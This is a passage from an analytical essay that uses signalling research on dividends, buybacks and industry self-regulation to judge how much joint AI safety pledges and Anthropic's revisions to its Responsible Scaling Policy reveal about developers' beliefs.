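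Money spent at the start also reveals little about intentions, in their analysis. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from being left alone while it builds power, so it will pay to appear restrained. A company that intends to race ahead could have the same motive to fund a prominent safety team, if that keeps regulators away in the meantime.

Both problems are probably milder for companies than for the state Patell and Guest worry about, which is so powerful that nobody could punish it. A developer still answers to courts and governments, which can raise penalties as the developer grows. Patell and Guest also stress that reassurance is easier when adversaries are unsure what is possible or intended, since it may only need to lower their fear below the point at which they would act.

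Among costly signals, they see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets placed in escrow and forfeited on a breach. A company could deposit some of its own shares this way. If the shares were worth 15 at signing and quadrupled in value along with G, the company would lose 60 by breaking its promise and gain only 28 by going ahead, so the pledge would still hold. Someone outside the company would have to decide whether the trigger had been met.

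## Dividends and share buybacks as firm and flexible promises

The pledge model can show which companies would make a firm promise, but only because it assumes what each company believes. Testing whether real companies reveal their beliefs this way requires cases where later events show whether those beliefs were accurate. Nobody has such a test for AI developers, but finance researchers have had one for decades because they can study how companies return money to shareholders.

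A company's managers usually know more than investors about its likely earnings. They can promise spare cash to shareholders as a dividend, which is hard to abandon, or as a share buyback, which is easy to abandon. The company's later results show whether its earnings rose, fell or became steadier.

### From a stated intention to a regular payment

The most flexible promise is an open-market buyback programme, in which a company announces that it intends to buy some of its own shares on the stock exchange, usually over a year or two. Chen and Obizhaeva (2022) point out in their research review, *Stock Buyback Motivations and Consequences*, that the company has no duty to buy any.

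A tender offer is a firmer promise. The company offers to buy a set number of shares directly from its shareholders, usually within about a month, and must go through with the purchase. In a fixed-price offer, it names the price at the start. In a Dutch auction, it names a price range, shareholders state the lowest price they would accept, and the company pays every seller the lowest price at which it can buy the number of shares it wants.

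A regular dividend is a cash payment on every share, which most American dividend payers make quarterly. The board can legally cut it, just as a developer can amend its safety framework. But *Stock repurchases* (Oded, 2011) notes that paying a dividend informally commits a company to future ones, and *The Information Content of Dividends* (Michaely, Rossi and Weber, 2017) finds that share prices systematically fall when companies cut or omit them. A dividend therefore ties a company's hands in Fearon's sense, because cutting it costs the company much more than its legal status suggests.

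### How investors respond to a firmer offer

A fixed-price tender offer can be a costly signal because managers, who generally keep their own shares in such offers, lose money if the company overpays. Suppose a company has 100 shares trading at 100 each and offers to buy 20 of them at 120. If the shares are really worth 130, the company is worth 13,000 and spends 2,400, which leaves 10,600 for the other 80 shares, or 132.5 each. If they are worth only 100, the purchase leaves 7,600, or 95 each. Managers who keep their shares gain only if the shares are worth more than 120.

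Comment and Jarrell (1991), in *The Relative Signalling Power of Dutch-Auction and Fixed-Price Self-Tender Offers*, compared how share prices reacted to buybacks and concluded that fixed-price offers were stronger signals that a share was undervalued than Dutch auctions or open-market programmes. Prices also rose more when insiders had their own wealth at risk. Oded, drawing on their study and two others, puts the average price rise at 15 percent for tender offers and 3 percent for open-market programmes. Tender offers tend to be larger, but the gap remains after researchers adjust for size.

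Some of the price rise may not reflect managers' beliefs. Comment and Jarrell found larger rises when companies sought to buy back a larger fraction of their shares. A bigger purchase could be a stronger signal, but a company that wants more shares may also have to pay more to persuade reluctant holders to sell.

Later earnings offer a more direct check. Lie's *An empirical analysis of the motivations for and wealth effects* examined 150 fixed-price offers and 110 Dutch auctions made between 1981 and 1994. Share prices rose on the announcements, but Lie found no evidence that earnings then improved or that the shares became less sensitive to market swings. The results were similar for both kinds of offer, and the size of the price rise was not significantly related to what followed. Lie acknowledged that earlier studies had found improvements. A share can also be undervalued because investors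 are too pessimistic about it, even if its earnings are not about to grow. Still, the stronger reaction to firmer offers does not by itself prove that investors learned something true.

### Why most companies choose the flexible form

Open-market programmes outnumber tender offers by about 10 to 1. Oded explains this with a model in which managers know no more than investors. A tender offer buys so many shares at once that large shareholders find it worth paying for research into the shares' true value. Other shareholders fear losing out to these better-informed ones, so the company has to offer a higher price. An open-market programme avoids this cost but leaves spare cash in the company for longer, where some of it is wasted. The model predicts that riskier companies will choose the flexible open-market form more often, even though their managers have no private information to reveal or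 hide.

Other motives affect the choice. Persons (1994), in *Signaling and Takeover Deterrence with Stock Repurchases*, argues that fixed-price offers are better signals but Dutch auctions are better at deterring takeovers. Dittmar (2000), in *Why Do Firms Repurchase Stock?*, found that companies bought back shares to take advantage of low prices throughout the period from 1977 to 1996. At times they also did so to return excess capital, change how much debt they carried or fend off a takeover.

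A flexible promise this common reveals little. Suppose half of all companies are confident and, as an extreme case, only confident companies make tender offers. About 82 percent of confident companies would still choose an open-market programme, and so would all the others. A company that lacks confidence would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely as a confident one to choose an open-market programme.

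### What happens to promises that nobody has to keep

Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, followed 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990. Within three years of announcing a programme, companies had bought on average 74 to 82 percent of the shares they announced, a high rate for a promise that was not legally binding.

However, Chen and Obizhaeva attribute to the same study a median completion rate below 50 percent. Both figures can be right only if many companies bought at least as much as they had announced, so the median may come from a different measure or a shorter period. The review also cites a median completion rate of 28.6 percent in Canada and a completion rate of 37 percent in Britain. In the United States, 24 percent of programmes between 1985 and 2012 involved no purchases in the financial year of the announcement.

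Managers who leave a buyback programme unfinished may still have been sincere when they announced it. Stephens and Weisbach found that companies bought back more shares after the shares had performed poorly and when more cash was coming in. Managers may have thought the shares were cheap, then stopped buying because the price rose or money ran short. An outsider who knew only that a company had abandoned its programme could not tell whether its managers had been bluffing.

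From January 2004, American regulators required companies to disclose each quarter's buybacks but left them free not to buy. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, tracked the 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to finish their programmes and finished them sooner. The disclosure rule seems to have helped, though it may not explain the whole change, because buybacks were growing quickly anyway. Chen and Obizhaeva estimate that companies in the S&P 500 index spent $127 billion on them in 2002 and $589 billion in 2007. If disclosure alone did have this effect, the European and Californian rules that make developers publish and explain revisions to their safety frameworks could make those frameworks firmer without taking away the right to amend them.

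### Lasting and temporary income

The choice between a dividend and a buyback seems to reflect how long managers expect the money to last. Jagannathan, Stephens and Weisbach (2000), in *Financial flexibility and the choice between dividends and stock repurchases*, studied American companies' use of the two between 1985 and 1996. They found that different kinds of companies used them, and that dividends grew steadily while buybacks rose and fell with the economy. Companies paid dividends from income that was likely to be permanent and bought back shares largely with temporary income. Consistent with this, buybacks by S&P 500 companies fell from $589 billion in 2007 to $137 billion in 2009, during the financial crisis.

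The pledge model would predict this. A company with lasting income loses little by starting a dividend, because it is unlikely to have to cut it later. A company whose cash came from one exceptionally good year would probably have to cut a dividend, so it buys back shares instead.

An investor can learn something from whether a company pays dividends or buys back shares, as well as from how much it pays out. It is harder to tell how much the investor learns from that choice, because most dividends come from mature companies with stable businesses, and investors can already identify those companies.

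### Dividends and future earnings

For a long time, the leading theories held that companies raised dividends because their managers expected higher earnings. Benartzi, Michaely and Thaler (1997), in *Do Changes in Dividends Signal the Future or the Past?*, found only limited support for this. Companies that raised their dividends had significant earnings growth that year and the year before, but no unexpected growth afterwards. The size of the dividend increase did not predict future earnings. Companies that cut their dividends had falling earnings in the year of the cut and the year before, but their earnings then rose significantly.

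Nissim and Ziv (2001) disputed this in *Dividend Changes and Future Profitability*, finding that earnings did move in the same direction as dividends in each of the two following years. *Dividend Changes Do Not Signal Changes in Future Profitability* (Grullon, Michaely and colleagues, 2005) found that this effect disappears once researchers allow for the uneven way earnings normally change. For instance, earnings that have dropped sharply tend to recover faster than those that have slipped a little. The dispute has continued, partly because the answer depends on how researchers measure earnings and over what period.

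### Steadier profits instead of higher ones

Share prices rise when companies increase their dividends, so if dividends don't predict higher earnings, investors must be responding to something else. *Signaling safety* (Michaely, Rossi and Weber, 2020) proposes that managers use dividend increases to signal how stable earnings will be.

Promising a dividend can cost one company more than another with the same average earnings. Suppose two companies each earn 100 on average, cannot borrow, and have a project that costs 60 and would bring a profit of 20. The steady company will earn either 95 or 105, and the volatile one either 70 or 130, with even odds. Each must decide whether to promise a dividend of 30 before it knows what it will earn. The steady company will have at least 65 left after paying the dividend, so it can always fund the project. The volatile company will have only 40 left in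 a bad year and must give the project up, so the promise costs it 10 on average. If announcing the dividend raises a company's value by less than 10, only the steady company will make the promise.

A share price can jump because investors expect more cash from the company or because they discount future cash less heavily. To test the idea, Michaely and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two in each company's stock returns. They measured volatility as the variance of the news about future cash, and compared the five years before each announcement with the five years after it. The sample covers dividend announcements from 1964 to 2013 and buyback announcements from 1980 to 2013.

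| Announcement | Number | Average change in cash-flow volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend increase | 2,441 | −15% |
| Dividend cut | 2,461 | +7% |
| First dividend | 1,069 | −20% |
| Dividend omitted | 1,233 | +6% |
| Share buyback | 2,662 | −15% |

The average level of cash-flow news did not change after any of these announcements. Larger dividend changes came with larger price reactions and larger changes in volatility. Benartzi and his co-authors had also found that earnings were less likely to fall after a dividend increase, which in hindsight hinted at the change in volatility.

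Michaely and colleagues have some evidence that dividends are signals, and don't rise only because companies become steadier and more generous as they mature. If a company gives up investment to pay a dividend, the same payment should reveal more when current earnings are small. They found that each dollar of dividend preceded a 25 percent larger fall in volatility at companies with smaller earnings, and that the results were stronger at companies with limited access to finance. But a company with nothing worth investing in can pay a large dividend without giving up any worthwhile investment, however volatile it is, much as the pauser can promise to stop because it would stop anyway.

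Buybacks also complicate the idea that firmer promises reveal more. Volatility fell by 15 percent on average after buyback announcements, the same as after dividend increases, even though a company that announces an open-market buyback isn't obliged to complete it. On this measure, returning cash to shareholders seems to matter more than how firmly the company commits to it.

The changes in volatility also varied widely around these averages. After dividend increases, the change had a standard deviation of 76 percentage points, five times the average fall. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, volatility fell after about 58 percent of the increases and 47 percent of the cuts. Seeing an increase instead of a cut would then give an investor a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25 in favor of a fall in volatility. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because estimating volatility from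 five years of returns adds noise. Even so, a dividend announcement can be weak evidence about any one company, although the pattern is clear across thousands of them.

### Reading AI commitments the same way

Dividend increases may show how certain companies are about their future earnings, although researchers spent years looking for higher earnings after them. Outsiders could make a similar mistake with AI developers by assuming that a firm safety commitment must show how dangerous a developer thinks its models are. The careful developer that wanted room to learn, for instance, refused an unbreakable pledge only because it was unsure how much harm going ahead would do. If it had signed, outsiders could have inferred that it was certain about the harm, but not how concerned it was.

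The form of a commitment may likewise reveal how long a developer expects to be able to afford it. If one company writes a safeguard into its customer contracts and another announces the same safeguard in a blog post, the first may just have steadier revenue or lower costs for running the safeguard, and isn't necessarily more worried.

Testing any of this on AI developers would be much harder. With a dozen companies and as much variation as Michaely and his co-authors found, the standard error on the average would be about 22 percentage points, larger than the 15-point effect. Detecting an effect of that size would take about a hundred independent cases, and developers that copy each other's frameworks are not independent.

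Share prices would also help less. They show within days how investors interpret a dividend, and investors mainly want to know what the company will earn. If a developer promised to pause at some trigger and its share price then fell, investors might think the trigger was close, or they might only expect the developer to lose sales to rivals.

A company's earnings also become public whichever promise it has made. But if an AI developer holds a model back, nobody finds out what the model would have done. If it releases the model and no catastrophe follows, that is weak evidence that the risk was zero rather than 5 percent. The outcome was certain in the first case and 95 percent likely in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05.

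## Joint pledges that most developers sign

In a joint pledge, every company signs the same text, often one negotiated with a government, so an outsider can learn only from who signs, who declines and what the signatories do afterwards. By contrast, a company that returns cash to shareholders decides how firmly to commit, and investors can compare its choice with other companies' choices. AI developers made three joint pledges between 2023 and 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed all of them.

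### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

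These companies disagreed in public about how dangerous AI was. Two months before the first signing, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had endorsed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears. Their companies all signed the same eight commitments anyway, which is close to pooling, where developers make the same choice whatever their private view of risk.

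Leaving would have had few consequences for them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments came with no penalties and that nobody set up a way to monitor them. The July version also covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company with no plans to build such a model was promising almost nothing. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model, which gave weaker developers something to comply with.

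### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team and whether it takes steps to protect children. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the commitment.

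The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3, followed by Anthropic at 80.0, Google at 76.7 and Microsoft at 73.3. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7. Apple came last with 13.3, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, against 44.6 for those that signed that September. On protecting model weights, eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The study gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another. Only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.)

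The scores partly measure how much a company publishes. A developer might guard its model weights carefully and have good reason not to explain how. Some points were also easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models. All sixteen got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the same government consortium.

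The companies differed much more on other indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute assess their models. They were also the only two to show that their adversarial testing covered every risk on the White House's list. These steps are better evidence of concern than a signature, but the two companies also made some of the most capable models, which the institute had most reason to examine.

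Meta's score makes it harder to read compliance as a sign of worry, since it matched Amazon's and beat those of ten other companies. Experience and resources may explain compliance better than worry does. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their results can't show whether signing changed what any company did.

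### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a broader pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government highlighted the Chinese and Emirati companies in its announcement.

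Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies promised to define thresholds for severe risk, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. Taken literally, this is a firm pledge to pause that the proceeder in the earlier example would refuse to sign. Yet the signatories included Meta, where LeCun still doubted the danger, and xAI, whose founder Elon Musk had called in 2023 for a six-month halt to training the largest models.

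The companies could all sign because each would set its own thresholds, after consulting governments and others, and would judge for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. A company that didn't want to stop could set the threshold high or move it later. The commitments were voluntary, with no formal penalty for leaving.

The Seoul text included one promise that outsiders could check. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's comparison of twelve published frameworks includes ten of the sixteen original signatories, along with Magic and Nvidia, which joined the pledge later. The other six original signatories, which are not in the comparison, are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published only days before the summit. xAI had a draft in time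 but did not publish a finished framework until August 2025.

Publishing a framework takes more effort than signing a declaration, so it should reveal more. But the six missing companies may have failed to publish one for reasons unrelated to their view of the danger. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. IBM and Samsung were building smaller models than the leading developers, and may have thought that a framework for extreme risks was barely relevant to them. METR's collection might also have missed a document published under another name. Among the ten that published, knowing only whether a company had met the deadline would not distinguish Anthropic from Meta.

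### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

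The Accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, examines the Accord's wording. The companies "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. They are a little firmer in a later sentence, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, where they describe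 themselves as "committed to doing this".

Firmer wording in a pledge doesn't help much if a company can decide what counts as an adequate audit. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, notes that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A signatory could therefore do very little without ever having to withdraw from the pact.

Huang, Amodei and Zuckerberg all signed the same pledge, although their public views had differed widely beforehand. In late July, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts, Huang defended open models, whose weights anyone can download, as useful to people defending against attacks. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, and Zuckerberg argued that wide access to powerful AI protects against control by a few companies and governments. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the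 Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow down.

Refusing to sign might have harmed developers in ways that had little to do with safety. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an administration that had spent two months restricting frontier models under few clear rules. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of another. Companies in that position have a strong reason to please the president, whatever they think about catastrophe. In the pledge model, this means B was large and r was small, so every type would sign.

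Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. An outsider could learn more from that than from the six signatures, but would first need to know whether the White House had asked Nadella and Bezos to sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges.

Joint statements can divide developers when the content suits some of them better than others. In July 2026, Huang persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in support of open models. Anthropic did not sign, as Willison (2026) noted. Three days later it published its own position, which stressed the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks and denied that it had ever sought a ban. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it also had a commercial reason not to sign, but OpenAI and Google had the same reason and signed anyway. Anthropic's absence from the letter is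 better evidence of its views than its signature on the Accord.

### Promising to slow down if everyone does

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace development deliberately. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

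OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to a need for such tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

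Neither company promised to slow down. At most, their endorsements suggest a pledge to slow down if everyone else does. A company risks little by signing such a pledge if it expects somebody to refuse. Suppose a company would lose 8 by stopping, whatever its rivals do, but would gain 2 in goodwill by signing. Suppose also that the pledge is unbreakable but takes effect only if every rival agrees, and that each rival independently has a 60 percent chance of agreeing.

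| Rivals that must agree | Chance that all agree | Expected cost to the proceeder | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4.8 | No |
| 2 | 36% | 2.9 | No |
| 3 | 22% | 1.7 | Yes |
| 5 | 8% | 0.6 | Yes |

With five rivals, a company that would welcome a slowdown signs the pledge, and so does one that strongly opposes slowing down. Also requiring China to take part would make the pledge even easier to sign. There may be excellent reasons to require this, since a slowdown that left out a capable rival might achieve little, but the condition also makes the pledge less informative.

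Real companies influence each other's decisions, and an early signature from a prominent developer may persuade others to sign. Signing becomes a bigger sacrifice as support grows. Once every rival has agreed, the last company knows that its signature would trigger the slowdown, so outsiders would learn far more from its decision than from the first company's.

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If so, a conditional promise that nobody can enforce is worthless. Suppose a company gets 4 by racing while the others slow down, 3 if everyone slows down, 2 if everyone races and 1 if it slows down alone. It does better by racing, whatever the others do. But if fear of catastrophe reduces the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5, the company would prefer to slow down as long as it was sure the others would too. Economists call this an assurance game. A company can claim to have these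 payoffs whether or not it does.

Companies in both games would also gain from inspectors who could hold everyone to a slowdown, since they prefer everyone slowing down (3) to everyone racing (2). A company that prefers a race would have no such reason to want inspectors. Spending money and staff on making a slowdown verifiable is therefore better evidence that a company wants one than an endorsement is, although it still wouldn't show which of the two games the company was playing. Experts told Nolan that the developers wanted neutral, government-backed verification.

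The statement attracted so many people partly because they could sign it for different reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised it for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was the right choice. It may well have been good politics, but it means that a signature doesn't show which view of the risks the signatory holds.

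The number of employees who signed is more revealing than the companies' endorsements, because employees may know about test results that their employers haven't published. According to early counts quoted by Mowshowitz, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some thought signing could hurt them. However, the percentages rely on LinkedIn's staff numbers, and signing is easier when the chief executive has signed too.

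Some conditional pledges depend on evidence instead of other companies' consent. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and the others pause related work. A company that has joined such a scheme can't expect to be released from its pledge because a rival refuses to agree. It can still sign without expecting to pause if it thinks that no model will fail. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

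### Who joined earlier schemes

Other industries have longer records of voluntary pledges, and researchers have compared the companies that joined with those that stayed out. The American chemical industry launched the Responsible Care programme after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but the association had no real sanctions for those that didn't.

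King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used toxic emissions records to compare members of a self-regulation programme with non-members. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Membership was therefore a slightly bad sign. For example, if 60 percent of dirtier companies join a programme and 40 percent of cleaner ones do, learning that a company has joined should raise by half the odds that it is one of the dirtier ones.

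A company with a poor record has more to gain from sharing its industry's good reputation, and it loses nothing by joining if nobody punishes members that fall short. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Lenox and Nash (2003) compared programmes run by four trade associations. They found that a programme without explicit sanctions could attract a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, and that a credible threat of expulsion helped to avoid this. None of the three AI pledges gives signatories a procedure for expelling a member.

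Among the 2023 signatories, the companies that joined first scored higher than those that joined later, so it would be going too far to conclude that the most reckless AI developers are the keenest to sign. But this compares members with each other, while King and Lenox compared members with outsiders. When almost every leading developer has signed, hardly any outsiders are left for that comparison.

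Companies' climate targets show what can happen when a promise falls due. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*) looked at 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. Nine percent missed their targets, and another 31 percent stopped reporting on them. The targets in the second group did not necessarily fail, since a company may have merged with another or replaced its target with a new one.

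The companies that missed their targets suffered no significant fall in share price and no significant damage to their press coverage or environmental ratings. Announcing the targets had improved both coverage and ratings. In the pledge model, this means B was positive and r was close to zero. AI developers may face closer scrutiny, because there are far fewer of them and several watchdog groups track their promises. But the silent revisions that Zhu found in safety frameworks suggest they too can drop a commitment without many people noticing.

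### Pledges that keep regulators away

A company may sign because it worries more about regulation than about its product. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled companies that restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for stricter laws is not worth the effort.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4, so the public would gain 6 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily take steps worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies have then avoided the law by doing part of what it would have required. To test this idea, Maxwell and his colleagues measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups. They found that a greater threat led companies to release less toxic pollution.

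A joint pledge is harder to interpret when developers sign it to avoid regulation. A developer that thinks AI is harmless wants to avoid a law it considers pointless, and a worried developer may want to avoid one it considers badly designed. Because both have a reason to sign, the signature is weaker evidence of which kind of developer signed, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. The best inference from the signature may be that the company thought regulation was likely.

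The circumstances of the 2026 Accord fit this motive. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes how calls to regulate AI grew in the weeks around the signing and the White House chose corporate self-policing instead. The motive fits Anthropic less well, since Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing in July. But a developer might ask for a single federal test to avoid several stricter state laws.

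In the model, companies can prevent a law only by doing something the public values, so an empty pledge would work only if the public couldn't tell it was empty. This makes the lack of monitoring in all three AI pledges more serious, because a signatory that does almost nothing might still help weaken support for a law.

### From pledges to norms and laws

A voluntary scheme cannot bind an unwilling developer, as Just Security argued about another of Trump's AI policies, the voluntary review of models before release. Supporters of joint pledges can reply that governments often turn them into firmer rules. The Biden administration said its 2023 executive order on AI built on the White House commitments. Trump later revoked the order, but the commitments formally survived. Only a few companies had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and California and the European Union now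 regulate what these documents must contain.

The signatories of the 2026 Accord themselves wrote that it may make sense to turn its four layers into law over time. "Pacing the Frontier" also found support in Congress. In the press release *STATEMENT*, New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed the employees and called for mandatory rules.

This doesn't prove that the pledges caused the laws, since governments worried enough to negotiate a pledge might have legislated anyway. But a joint pledge gives lawmakers a text that companies have already called reasonable, which makes it harder for those companies to argue later that the same steps are impossible. This can happen even if the companies signed for different reasons, so a developer that wasn't worried about risk and signed for the publicity may eventually be required by law to do what it promised.

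Some lawmakers still want voluntary coordination alongside the laws they have passed. In September 2026, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI asked the leading developers to work together to pace development, in a letter published through the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

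## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic unilaterally promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Anthropic has published each version of its safety policy and explained most of the changes, so outsiders can compare its stated reasons with what it was doing at the time.

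### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks allowed, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic could train such a model only if terrorists and criminals probably couldn't steal its weights. It could release the model only if expert testers had tried to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

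Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could meet these requirements. It would test a model every three months and whenever the model's effective compute (which combines computing power with improvements in training methods) grew fourfold. If a test showed warning signs before the security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too conservative. If the danger was real, it would not resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and senior managers would consider deleting them.

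Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it predicted that its ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints that may become relevant in the next year or two". If Anthropic meant this prediction, it was not the doubter in the pledge model, and it must have either been willing to stop or expected that it could revise the promise with few consequences.

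The board could revise the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic expected most revisions to be small. It could imagine loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. Anthropic did not accept ordinary competition as a reason to do so. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

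### Narrower versions

| Version | Date | Main change to the pledge | Nearby release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | Claude 2, ten weeks earlier |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Ties the pause in training to one security standard | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks earlier |
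| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the security standard | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the promise to pause alone | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still committed the company to pausing training, but only until it met the ASL-3 Security Standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve simpler interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic thought harsher steps, such as deleting model weights, "should rarely be necessary". It also stopped treating the self-replication test as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, because it had concluded that self-replication abilities at the original threshold did not need such strong safeguards.

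Other parts of version 2.0 were stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. It expected the ASL-3 Security Standard to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. It also said that if it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

Version 2 also included a clause, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), under which Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger, a kind of argument it had ruled out in 2023. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

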